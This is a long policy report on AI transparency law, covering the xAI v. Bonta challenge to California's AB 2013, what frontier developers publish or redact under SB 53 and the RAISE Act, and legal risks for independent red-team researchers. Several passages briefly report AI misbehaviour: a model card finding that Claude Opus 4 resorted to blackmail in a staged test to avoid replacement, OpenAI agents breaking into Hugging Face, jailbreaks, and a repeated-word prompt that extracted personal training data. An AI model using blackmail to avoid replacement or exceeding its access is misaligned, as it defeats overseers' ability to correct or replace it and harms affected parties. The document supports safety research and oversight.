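On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked enforcement against it while the case continued. To get one, xAI had to show that it was likely to win.

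Judge Bernal found xAI's trade secret claim too abstract. xAI had explained why datasets can be valuable to AI companies in general, but not what was special about its own. Fisher Phillips' *Court Upholds California AI Transparency Law* quotes his criticism of xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals", which made it hard to find that trade secrets were at stake. He did not rule that information about datasets can never be a trade secret, and xAI could still provide specifics.

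He was brisker about vagueness, observing that xAI "seems to understand and use with ease" the word "dataset" throughout its complaint.

On speech, the judge treated the required summaries as probably commercial speech, a category that began with advertising and gets less protection than political opinion. He therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a state needs a substantial interest and a law that reasonably fits it. According to xAI, he felt bound by the Ninth Circuit's ruling on drug prices, which had extended "commercial speech" to cover information about a product even when the company isn't advertising. He thought it was enough that consumers could use the summaries to evaluate xAI's models.

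Bernal later paused the rest of the case until the appeal is over, and the law remains in force.

### How to prove a secret without giving it away

Bernal's order puts xAI in a difficult position. To prove that it has a trade secret, a company must describe it well enough for a judge to distinguish it from common knowledge, but doing so in a public filing destroys the secret. In its motion, xAI gives legal text from the website Justia or the Government Publishing Office as an example of a useful but less obvious source. It says only that "some" developers may use these, so a reader can't tell whether xAI has any such source of its own.

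Courts have ways around most of this. A company can file sensitive details under seal, subject to a protective order like those in the OpenAI litigation. xAI cites one of those orders as evidence that training data is secret. The company could describe two or three datasets in a sealed statement, explain what each adds to Grok, and ask the judge to decide on that basis. California's lawyers could respond to the statement, but outside researchers who disputed xAI's view of the data's value would not see it.

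xAI must also show that the information is not generally known, and sealing doesn't help with that. It can describe its own data, but its competitors hide theirs, so it will struggle to show that they don't use the same sources. If Open Future is right that the leading developers train on much the same public web, some of what each company keeps secret may be standard practice. Information can remain a trade secret when one or two rivals have found it independently, but it has little value as a secret if all of them have.

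xAI claims that its choice and combination of data sources is a trade secret, and US courts accept that a novel combination of public information can qualify as one. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a guide from an AI policy group that supports the law, overstates this claim when it accuses xAI of treating other people's personal data and copyrighted works as its own proprietary information.

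The paradox is therefore mostly a problem of procedure. It doesn't justify letting a company describe its secrets only in general terms, because then any developer could defeat a disclosure law by saying that its secrets are too valuable to describe. But AB 2013 makes the problem worse than necessary, because a developer that thinks one of the twelve answers would reveal a secret can't ask an official to review that answer in confidence. It has to publish the secret, give a vague answer and hope it complies, or sue.

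### The appeal

xAI asked the Ninth Circuit in May to overturn Bernal's decision, which it called "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. California replied in July that facts which help people choose between AI models are "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). It also repeated that xAI had not named a single trade secret it would have to publish.

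Several groups filed briefs on California's side:

- Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), joined by 28 scholars and organisations, compared the summaries to the ingredient label on food. Its brief asks the court to use the lenient test from *Zauderer* (1985), in which the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers to include certain facts in their advertisements. That test covers disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial, provided they aren't unjustified or too burdensome.
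- The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends speakers against the government, also wants a relaxed standard. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that transparency laws can break the hold that large companies have over information about their systems.
- A group of AI researchers joined CAIDP and another association in the brief that bears most directly on safety. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) summarises their position that nobody can meaningfully assess a model without basic information about its training data, which may hide illegal material or the answers to test questions.

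xAI says that *Zauderer* applies only to corrections of misleading advertising. It relies instead on *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law that made social media companies report on their content moderation policies.

The judges heard argument on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The question is a good one because California defends the law partly on the ground that it requires little, yet the law's list of topics is open-ended and the attorney general could later ask for more. The researchers' brief makes the question harder to answer, since the information they want for assessing models is more specific than anything xAI has published. The court had not published a decision by 28 November.

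### What a ruling could do to safety disclosure laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. A broad First Amendment ruling could endanger both laws, along with Illinois's SB 315, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. The appeal concerns only a temporary order, but the judges' reasoning would bind lower courts across the western states.

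| If the Ninth Circuit... | AB 2013 | Safety disclosure laws |
|---|---|---|
| applies strict scrutiny to compelled disclosure | Probably blocked for xAI | Nearly all open to challenge |
| applies intermediate scrutiny and upholds the order | Stays in force | Likely to survive, but companies have more room to sue |
| applies *Zauderer* and upholds the order | Stays in force | Well protected for plain facts, less clearly for judgements about risk |
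| rules for xAI on trade secrets | California must protect secrets or pay for them | Little change where developers may redact secrets |
| rules for xAI on vagueness | Legislators must define the terms | Little change if the duties are specific |

Disclosure laws would be most at risk if courts applied strict scrutiny. A state would have a better case for a safety law than for AB 2013, because preventing mass casualties is a stronger interest than helping people choose a chatbot. But it would also have to show that public disclosure was necessary, and a developer could argue that a confidential report to a regulator would be enough. If that argument succeeded, outside evaluators would lose documents that they can now check against a model's behaviour.

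Supporters of transparency tend to see *Zauderer* as the safest outcome, and for a list of data sources it is. But safety laws also require companies to disclose things that are not simple facts, such as how they decide that a risk is acceptable. These disclosures are more like the content moderation policies in *X Corp.* than an ingredient label. The Ninth Circuit's approach to drug-price disclosure might protect such laws better, despite its stricter test, because the court upheld a duty for companies to explain their reasoning.

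A win for xAI on trade secrets would matter less for SB 53, because that law lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish. Sokhansanj calls this a safety valve that reduces the risk of takings claims. It may also mean that the public sees less.

Benjamin Rashkovich, a lawyer for Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, told Transformer that he expects the courts to lean towards California. He worries more about repeated challenges, since a law that courts keep suspending and reviving can leave the public uninformed while models improve quickly. The Supreme Court may also change the rules, whatever the Ninth Circuit decides. In June, the Supreme Court asked the federal government for its views on the drug-pricing case, which it does for only about a dozen petitions a term (Morgan, 2026, *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge to Oregon Compelled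 Speech*). If the justices take that case and reject the Ninth Circuit's reading of commercial speech, Bernal's ruling on speech will lose its main precedent.

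## What frontier developers publish, redact and withhold

Frontier developers still decide most of what the public learns about their models. Since 2023, leading developers have published a fair amount about how their models behave in tests and very little about how they build them. California and New York now require developers to disclose more about safety, but both states let them redact trade secrets, and neither gives outsiders a way to contest a redaction.

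### The GPT-4 report

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) used two sentences to describe how the model was built. GPT-4 was a Transformer, the standard design for language models, which OpenAI had trained to predict the next token in public and licensed text and then adjusted using human feedback. The report gave no further details about the model, such as its size, hardware, computing power, dataset or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

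OpenAI had disclosed much more about its earlier models. In 2019 it held back the full version of GPT-2 for about nine months because it feared misuse, but it published a paper on how it had built the model. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size (175 billion weights) and the share of training text that came from each dataset. With GPT-4, it withheld both the weights and the description of how it had built the model.

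Outsiders had to guess how much text the model was trained on. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) combined an estimate of the model's size with scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training data. It arrived at about 28 trillion tokens, some 60 times what was available for GPT-3, with no clear explanation of where so much text could have come from. Such an estimate doesn't help an evaluator find out what dangerous material the training data contained.

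OpenAI did publish more about safety. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that the company described six months of work on alignment, including an extra reward for safe answers during training. A separate "system card" covered the model's risks and safeguards. OpenAI also promised to share further technical details with third parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. Nearly three years later, *Frontier AI Auditing* found that evaluators still rarely received even basic documentation.

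### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have tracked these habits since October 2023. They ask 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, about a company's flagship model and award a point for each one on which the company has disclosed enough. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), the latest edition, has 34 indicators for the resources that go into a model, 30 for the model itself and 36 for how people use it. Two researchers scored each answer separately, and the companies could then respond.

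The table gives total scores out of 100, followed by the 2025 results on training data and outside evaluation.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | How it acquired its data (of 12) | Size, make-up and access (of 5) | Names the outside parties it hires to evaluate risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | 3 | 0 | Yes |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | 4 | 0 | No |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | 2 | 0 | Yes |
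| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 | 2 | 1 | No |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | 4 | 1 | No |
| xAI | – | – | 14 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 | 3.7 | 0.8 | 5 of 13 |

The fall in 2025 looks worse than it was because both the indicators and the way the researchers gathered information changed. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers deliberately made several of the others harder. In 2024, all 14 companies submitted their own reports, which often contained facts they had never published. In 2025, only seven did, so the researchers searched public documents for information on the other six, including Anthropic.

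Some of the decline is real, though. In 2024, the Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it used, but it stopped in 2025. Fewer companies now describe the stages of training.

None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the questions used to test the model, so readers can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorized answers. The column on outside evaluators is also weaker evidence of scrutiny than it seems, because a company gets the point for naming them, even if they had only a few days with the model.

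IBM scored 95 out of 100 on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index and earned every point on training data. Wan and colleagues conclude that secrecy is largely a company's own choice. IBM's score partly supports this, since it shows that a commercial developer can disclose this much. But IBM sells mainly to businesses and put the total cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite model at about $10 million. The same disclosure would probably do OpenAI much more commercial harm.

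### What system cards contain

System cards, which Google calls model cards, have become the main public documents on the safety of individual models. They can include unfavorable findings. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 reported that the model often resorted to blackmail in a staged scenario to avoid being replaced, and that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had advised against releasing an early version. But the card described the training data only in broad categories, such as public internet data, material from third parties and synthetic data.

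The scores from Wan and colleagues allow a comparison of three developers. They cover other company documents as well as the cards.

| Did the company disclose... | OpenAI, o3 | Anthropic, Claude 4 | Google, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the safeguards it added after initial training? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| which risk each safeguard addresses? | Yes | Yes | No |
| how well the safeguards work? | Yes | Yes | No |
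| how it protects the weights from theft? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| the results of its risk tests, at release? | Yes | Yes | No |
| the code and prompts needed to repeat those tests? | No | No | No |

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed more about safety than Google but less about data. OpenAI got one of the 17 points for data acquisition and properties, Anthropic three and Google four. Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after making the model available in March 2025.

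The last row matters most for outside evaluation. If a company reports that its model failed a test on biological weapons, a reader needs to know how hard the testers tried to make it succeed. Publishing every prompt could help someone build a weapon, so there's a good case for withholding some. The case is much weaker for tests of whether a model flatters its users or cheats at coding.

### What California and New York let developers redact

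California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, whose final amendments the governor signed in March, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They define a "large" frontier developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

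Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they handle catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Under these rules, Google could no longer release a frontier model in California weeks before reporting on the model's catastrophic risks.

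The redaction clauses are almost identical in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a copy of the Californian law, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*:

- **Grounds.** A developer may redact what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law.
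- **Explanation.** The published version must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows.
- **Retention.** The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years.

Neither law defines a trade secret, so the general test presumably applies, and a finding that a safeguard fails could meet it. Fear of being sued is not a listed ground for redaction, so a developer that wants to hide a fact because it might help a plaintiff would have to cite another ground, and "trade secret" is the most flexible one.

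An outside researcher who doubts a redaction can't do much about it. In California the attorney general enforces the law through civil penalties, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but the RAISE Act gives private parties no right to sue. Either attorney general could presumably obtain the unredacted text during an investigation, but would first need a reason to open one.

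New York nearly adopted a stronger system. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an earlier version of the act that would have required developers to make unredacted safety protocols available to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, and to hire an independent auditor every year. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final law omits the audits. Its redaction clause requires the developer only to keep the full text. An auditor who had read the full text could have told the public whether the redactions protected real secrets or only hid embarrassing results.

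### Leaving things out without redacting them

Developers often don't need to redact a finding to withhold it, because the law requires only a summary. Suppose a company finds that its filter misses a third of the dangerous requests written in an uncommon language. If it put that figure in its report and redacted it, it would have to disclose the redaction and justify it. It could instead leave the figure out and write that its safeguards "substantially reduce" the risk.

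Both laws set some limit on this by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But they excuse statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. New York also requires frameworks to describe the company's practices "in detail", a phrase missing from the equivalent Californian clause. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists the level of detail in these frameworks among the choices California still has to make as it implements SB 53. That choice may matter more to outside evaluators than the redaction clause, since they can at least see when something has been redacted.

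The public can't see incident reports. California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and New York requires them to report one to a new office within 72 hours. Both states exempt these reports from their public records laws, along with the summaries of risks from internal use that large developers must normally send every three months. The public will get only annual reports with anonymised, combined information, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York, and officials must leave out anything that would compromise a trade secret.

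The definition of an incident is also narrow. It mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic damage, but it also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that greatly increases catastrophic risk. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Outside researchers could investigate only on OpenAI's terms. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company asked the state to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed.

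### Why developers stay silent

The GPT-4 report gave competition and safety as reasons for withholding details in a single sentence, without explaining which reason applied to which detail. Developers also worry about lawsuits, and "safety" can mean either protecting their own systems or keeping dangerous knowledge from the public. Each of these motives would lead a company to behave differently.

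| Reason for silence | What the company would hide | Whom it could still tell | When it could speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Training methods, data mix, model size | Evaluators and officials bound to confidentiality | Once rivals know, or the model is obsolete |
| Legal exposure | Sources of data, known failures | Its own lawyers, and few others | After a settlement, a favourable ruling or the deadline for suing |
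| Security | Weights, details of its defences | Vetted people on secure systems | Once it has replaced the defences |
| Misuse | Dangerous instructions, unfixed weaknesses | Officials, and whoever can fix the problem | Once they have fixed it |

The third column is probably the most useful test of motive. A company that fears only its rivals loses little by showing its data to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement, but one that fears lawsuits has more reason to refuse, because plaintiffs could demand the auditor's report in discovery. If developers gave evaluators their training methods but withheld their lists of sources, that would suggest they feared lawsuits. They have mostly withheld both so far, which makes the motives hard to tell apart this way.

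In the 2025 index, Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright suits discourage companies from describing their data. But OpenAI and Anthropic also scored zero out of nine for disclosure about computing power, and disclosing how many chips a company used doesn't infringe copyright. Competition more likely explains that silence, and it may also explain much of the silence about data.

Legal and commercial risk explains better than fear of misuse why companies publish more about their models' capabilities than about their dangers. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, while only four published risk results at release. Good capability scores attract customers, but a documented risk could help someone sue after an accident. Fear of misuse might justify withholding the details of a risk test, but rarely the fact that the company ran one.

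Claims that security justifies withholding information need to be checked case by case. Anthropic and Google cited security as a reason not to answer some of the index's questions. Yet both described how they protect their model weights from theft, which seems like one of the more sensitive subjects on the list. They evidently didn't consider a general description dangerous, though a detailed account of their defences would be.

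### When secrecy protects the public

Developers have good reasons to keep some things secret, including model weights. Anyone who stole a frontier model's weights could run the model without the developer's filters and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The developer could not correct or recall the stolen copy. Publishing the weights would carry the same risk, however much it helped evaluators.

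Developers also withhold details of dangerous discoveries. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, reports that, while testing unreleased models, each company found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first, and they have not named the algorithms or explained their methods. Publishing everything immediately could have given criminals and hostile governments a means of attack before anyone had time to replace the vulnerable systems.

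The companies' behaviour is much better explained by fear of misuse than by fear of competition. They announced that the problem existed, warned officials who could act on it, and rescheduled their own switch to newer, unaffected standards for the first half of 2027, earlier than planned. Outsiders still can't judge which systems are in danger or whether the companies are withholding more than they need to.

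Outsiders don't have to rely entirely on the companies' word. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026). Developers could allow a similar check on their safety reports by letting an independent reviewer read the full text and state publicly whether the redactions were justified.

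## Independent researchers, terms of service and anti-circumvention law

Anyone with an account can test a released model without asking its developer, and much of what the public knows about weak safeguards comes from people who did. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists many of their findings, including weaknesses in how models handle less widely spoken languages and ways to remove a model's safeguards through the developer's own retraining service. But developers' terms of service often forbid this testing, and a company can suspend a tester's account without going to court. Researchers also worried about section 1201 of the US copyright statute, which bans bypassing digital locks.

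### What the terms prohibited

A developer's usage policy lists what people may not do with its models, and its terms of service make that policy part of the contract. Safety testers can therefore breach the contract by asking a chatbot how to make a nerve agent, even if they only want to check whether it will answer.

Longpre and colleagues compared seven companies in March 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all prohibited jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) in their terms and did not make clear when research was acceptable. The companies differed more in how they enforced their rules.

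| Company, March 2024 | Gave users some justification for enforcement | Had an appeals process | Had suspended researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | No | None found | Yes |
| Google | Yes | None found | None known |
| Meta | No | None found | None known |

The comparison left out xAI, and developers often revise their terms. The lack of recorded suspensions by Meta is also weak evidence that it tolerates independent testing, since researchers could download its Llama 2 model and test it on their own computers without an account that Meta could suspend.

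Researchers also had no clear guidance on whether they could publish a working jailbreak or whether they had to warn the company first. Some shared their results only with close contacts, so others couldn't repeat the tests or learn from them.

### The safe harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to make two voluntary promises. The first is a legal safe harbour, under which a company would not sue a researcher who acted in good faith. The company would waive any terms that forbid the research, make no claim under section 1201, and treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law that allows lawsuits against people who access a computer without permission. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that she had acted in good faith.

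In return, she would test only the systems the company had listed and avoid harming users. She would report any flaw promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If she came across other people's personal data, she would stop, report it and delete her copies.

In early 2024 Anthropic and Meta already had safe harbours for conventional security research, but both companies kept "final and sole discretion" over what counted as good faith. A company embarrassed by a report has a reason to decide that the researcher acted in bad faith, so the protection is least reliable when the researcher most needs it. Under the proposal, a researcher could instead defend her conduct in court.

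The second promise is a technical safe harbour, which would protect researchers' accounts. A company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith research, and it would restore any account it had suspended by mistake. It could do this in two ways:

- **Vetting in advance.** Universities or nonprofits would approve researchers and give them traceable access keys, and would answer for any misuse. Meta already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data.
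- **Appeals afterwards.** The company would keep the power to suspend accounts but would have to explain its decisions, ideally to an independent reviewer.

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a company could undermine the first option by accepting only friendly partners. Neither promise protects anyone from prosecution. In some countries, generating certain images is a crime even when done to test a filter, and a developer can't waive criminal law.

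### How strong is the evidence of deterrence?

Account suspensions are the clearest evidence. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity. They did describe the case of their co-author Reid Southen, an artist who examined whether Midjourney's image generator reproduced other people's work. Midjourney suspended him repeatedly without warning or explanation. Midjourney also warned in its terms that if users knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Suspended testers can lose hundreds of dollars in fees, and the company that suspends them may also block their credit cards and email addresses.

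The rest of the evidence comes mostly from informal conversations among the researchers and their colleagues. Some people chose safer subjects, such as testing a model's text rather than its images or tool use. Others believed knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into the company's research programme. The researchers admit this sample leaves out anyone who was too worried to start, so it can't show how much research never happened.

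Supporters of legal protection have offered similar testimony. The Hacking Policy Council (2024), an industry group, told the US Copyright Office that the large number of signatures on an open letter showed that a chilling effect was highly likely. Boucher, an independent tester, told the Office that the lack of protection discouraged work like his. These statements show that people were worried, but signing a letter does not show that a researcher abandoned a project. The evidence from social media research is somewhat better. Longpre and colleagues cite a November 2023 report in which more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying X, formerly Twitter, for fear that Elon Musk would sue them.

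Researchers published many jailbreaks even while the terms of service prohibited them, and Longpre and colleagues describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. The terms clearly didn't stop independent testing, but they may have skewed which models were tested. Most testing focused on OpenAI's models and Meta's downloadable ones, so outsiders probably learned less about the weaknesses of other companies' closed models.

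### Who has adopted a safe harbour?

OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its legal promise to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues still found the scope ambiguous. The word "academic" might exclude journalists or an artist like Southen. A promise not to sue also doesn't stop OpenAI from closing a researcher's account.

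HackerOne, which helps companies reward outsiders for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. Johnson (2026) reports in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that it also covers people who study safety problems and other unexpected behaviour. This improves on older safe harbours, which covered little beyond problems like unauthorised access to accounts. But the framework is voluntary, so it helps testers only if the developer of the model they are testing has adopted it.

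Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten state bills on frontier AI and found no safe harbour in any of them for a related group, people who use AI to look for flaws in other software. The bills regulate developers, but they could affect these researchers indirectly. A Michigan bill would require large developers to plan for cyberattacks "assisted by a foundation model". That duty would give developers good reason to suspend anyone who looks like an attacker, as security researchers often do.

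### Section 1201 and the request for an exemption

Congress passed section 1201 in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. As the U.S. Copyright Office explains, it generally forbids people to "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access to" a copyrighted work. The encryption on a film disc is a typical example of such a measure. Bypassing it can be illegal even if no copyright infringement follows.

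Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from anti-circumvention law on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who runs the Copyright Office. An existing exemption already protected good-faith research into security flaws. A 2023 petition requested one for research into bias in generative AI, a subject its supporters came to describe as "trustworthiness". They wanted to protect people who test whether a model discriminates or produces harmful content, because these problems may not count as security flaws.

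The request had influential support. Cohen, in *HackerOne Applauds Senator Warner's Support for Legal Protection of AI Red Teaming*, quotes a letter in which Senator Mark Warner called such research essential to public safety. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which the Copyright Office must consult, also backed an exemption similar to the one for security research.

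The Register, Shira Perlmutter, advised the Librarian to refuse the exemption on 18 October 2024, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), and the Librarian agreed. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that she accepted the importance of trustworthy AI but thought the researchers' problems came from "third-party control of online platforms" rather than from section 1201. She suggested that legislators or another agency might be better placed to help. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that Suzy Wilson, an official at the Office, said the decision was not a judgement on the research itself, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201".

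This reasoning is persuasive. If OpenAI suspends a researcher's account, permission to bypass a lock won't restore her access. If she types a jailbreak into a chatbot she is allowed to use, she may get an answer the developer wanted to prevent, but she doesn't get access to the underlying code. Some of the locks may not even protect a copyrighted work, since model weights probably have no copyright.

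In *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy welcomed part of the Office's decision. The Center read it as clarifying that common AI research techniques do not violate section 1201 on their own. A researcher could cite this if a developer threatened her with legal action, though a court might disagree with the Office.

An exemption would have been narrow in any case. It covers bypassing a lock but not supplying other people with tools to do so, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2021). A law firm's guide, *The 2027 DMCA Section 1201 Rulemaking Is Underway*, points out that an exemption also does not excuse a breach of contract. The table shows which obstacles each form of protection would remove.

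| Obstacle | Legal safe harbour | Technical safe harbour | Section 1201 exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer suspends the account | No | Yes | No |
| The developer sues for breach of its terms | Yes | No | No |
| The developer sues under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Yes | No | No |
| The developer sues under section 1201 | Yes | No | Yes, for bypassing a lock |
| The government prosecutes | No | No | Only for charges of bypassing a lock |

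In 2022 the US Department of Justice adopted a policy that prosecutors should not charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy reduces researchers' risk of prosecution but doesn't stop a company from suing them.

The next round of exemptions is under way. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* gives 24 August 2026 as the deadline for petitions. On 28 October the Office grouped the proposals into ten classes. Evidence is due from supporters by 7 December and from opponents by 22 February 2027, and replies are due on 22 March. Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

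*The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter article, reports that the Office intends to renew the security research exemption. The Office also plans to renew two exemptions for text and data mining by academics at nonprofit institutions. In response to publishers, it confirmed that these researchers may bypass locks to compile AI training data, within the exemptions' limits. US copyright law therefore gives academics more explicit permission to collect data for building an AI model than to test one for bias. This follows from the Office's reasoning, because publishers lock digital books, while chatbot users already have access without bypassing a lock.

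### *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*

A lawsuit over social media research shows what might happen if a developer sued a tester. The nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate published reports on hate speech and misinformation on X after Musk bought the platform. X sued the center in 2023, claiming breach of contract and a violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, according to an account Nayar co-wrote for EFF, a supporter of the center.

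X based its contract claim on its terms of service, which forbade collecting posts automatically without its consent. The Center's researchers gathered public posts anyway and used them in a report. Advertisers then left, and X wanted the Center to pay for the lost business, which SHOOTonline puts in the millions of dollars.

At a hearing in early 2024, Judge Charles Breyer questioned how the Center could have broken any rules by reporting on posts that were already public. He dismissed the case that March. The main weakness he saw was in X's claim for damages. X had lost money because advertisers reacted to what the Center published, not because someone copied its posts. A company seeking compensation for harmful speech normally has to show that the speech was false, and X had not sued for defamation.

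X appealed. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that the judges seemed sceptical at the argument on 30 September 2026. One questioned X's claim for contract damages, and another doubted that the Center and a second nonprofit could be liable for publishing true information.

Suppose a researcher sends a chatbot 10,000 prompts, gets past its safeguards in 800 cases and publishes the 8% failure rate. If the figure is accurate and customers leave because of it, the developer would struggle, under Breyer's reasoning, to recover its lost sales from her. It might still claim the cost of investigating her account, which would probably be small.

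Even a researcher who wins in court can be harmed by the lawsuit. The court heard X's appeal three years after the company sued, and few independent testers can pay lawyers for that long. A chatbot developer can also stop a researcher more easily than X could stop the Center, because posts on X are visible to other people, while the researcher sees a chatbot's answers only through her own account. If the developer suspends that account, her research ends that day, and she has to bring any lawsuit herself.

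### OpenAI's complaint about the Times's prompts

When The New York Times sued OpenAI, its complaint included examples of GPT-4 reproducing long passages from its articles almost word for word. In February 2024 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss part of the case and accused the newspaper of hacking its products. OpenAI said someone working for the Times had needed tens of thousands of attempts and used deceptive prompts that broke OpenAI's terms. The Times replied that it had simply used ChatGPT to look for evidence of copying.

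OpenAI exaggerated in calling it "hacking", since its complaint was about prompts that someone typed into a product, not a break-in to its computers. It had a stronger point about the number of attempts, which matters for market harm, but a court can consider that without deciding whether the Times broke a contract.

The Times's main copying claims went ahead anyway. If a developer could use its terms to exclude such evidence, publishers might never reach discovery. Meta's licence for Llama 2 created a more direct obstacle because, according to Longpre and colleagues, it ended a user's access if someone used the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation.

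The dispute also shows why a safe harbour needs to cover research that is against the company's interests. The Times hoped to win a great deal of money and was not a neutral safety researcher, but its prompts exposed a flaw that OpenAI said it would fix. Longpre and colleagues propose that companies promise not to limit research on the grounds that it might harm the company. A narrower promise covering only "academic" safety research would not have protected the newspaper's lawyers.

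### Do developers need these terms?

Cost is the weakest justification for restricting independent research. Measuring how often a safeguard fails can take thousands of queries, but researchers who use a developer's paid API pay much of that cost. Vetting researchers is more expensive. Longpre and colleagues suggest that some applicants to access programmes never get an answer because companies have assigned few staff to read applications. Universities could do some of the vetting.

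Privacy is a more serious concern, because models can memorise personal information. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, and it eventually produced text from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. A ban on such experiments would have stopped only the researchers who obeyed it, and others could still have found the flaw. Rules requiring testers to stop when they find personal information, report it and delete it would protect privacy better.

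Developers' strongest objection to a safe harbour for researchers is the risk of misuse. A person who wants help with a weapon can claim to be a safety researcher, and a company can't easily check. Longpre and colleagues reply that their safe harbour would protect only conduct that a researcher could justify afterwards, so it wouldn't help criminals. This is convincing for the promise not to sue, because someone planning an attack isn't likely to worry about a breach of contract suit. It is less convincing for the promise to keep accounts open, because if reviewers decide a month later that a tester was lying, closing her account won't take back the instructions she received.

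Whether a researcher needs approval in advance should probably depend on what she is testing. It makes sense to require approval for tests involving biological weapons and serious cyberattacks, even though this will delay some honest researchers. For tests of bias, flattery or copied text, a false claim to be a researcher does little damage, so developers could allow the work without vetting anyone.

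## Invited evaluators and the contracts that govern their access

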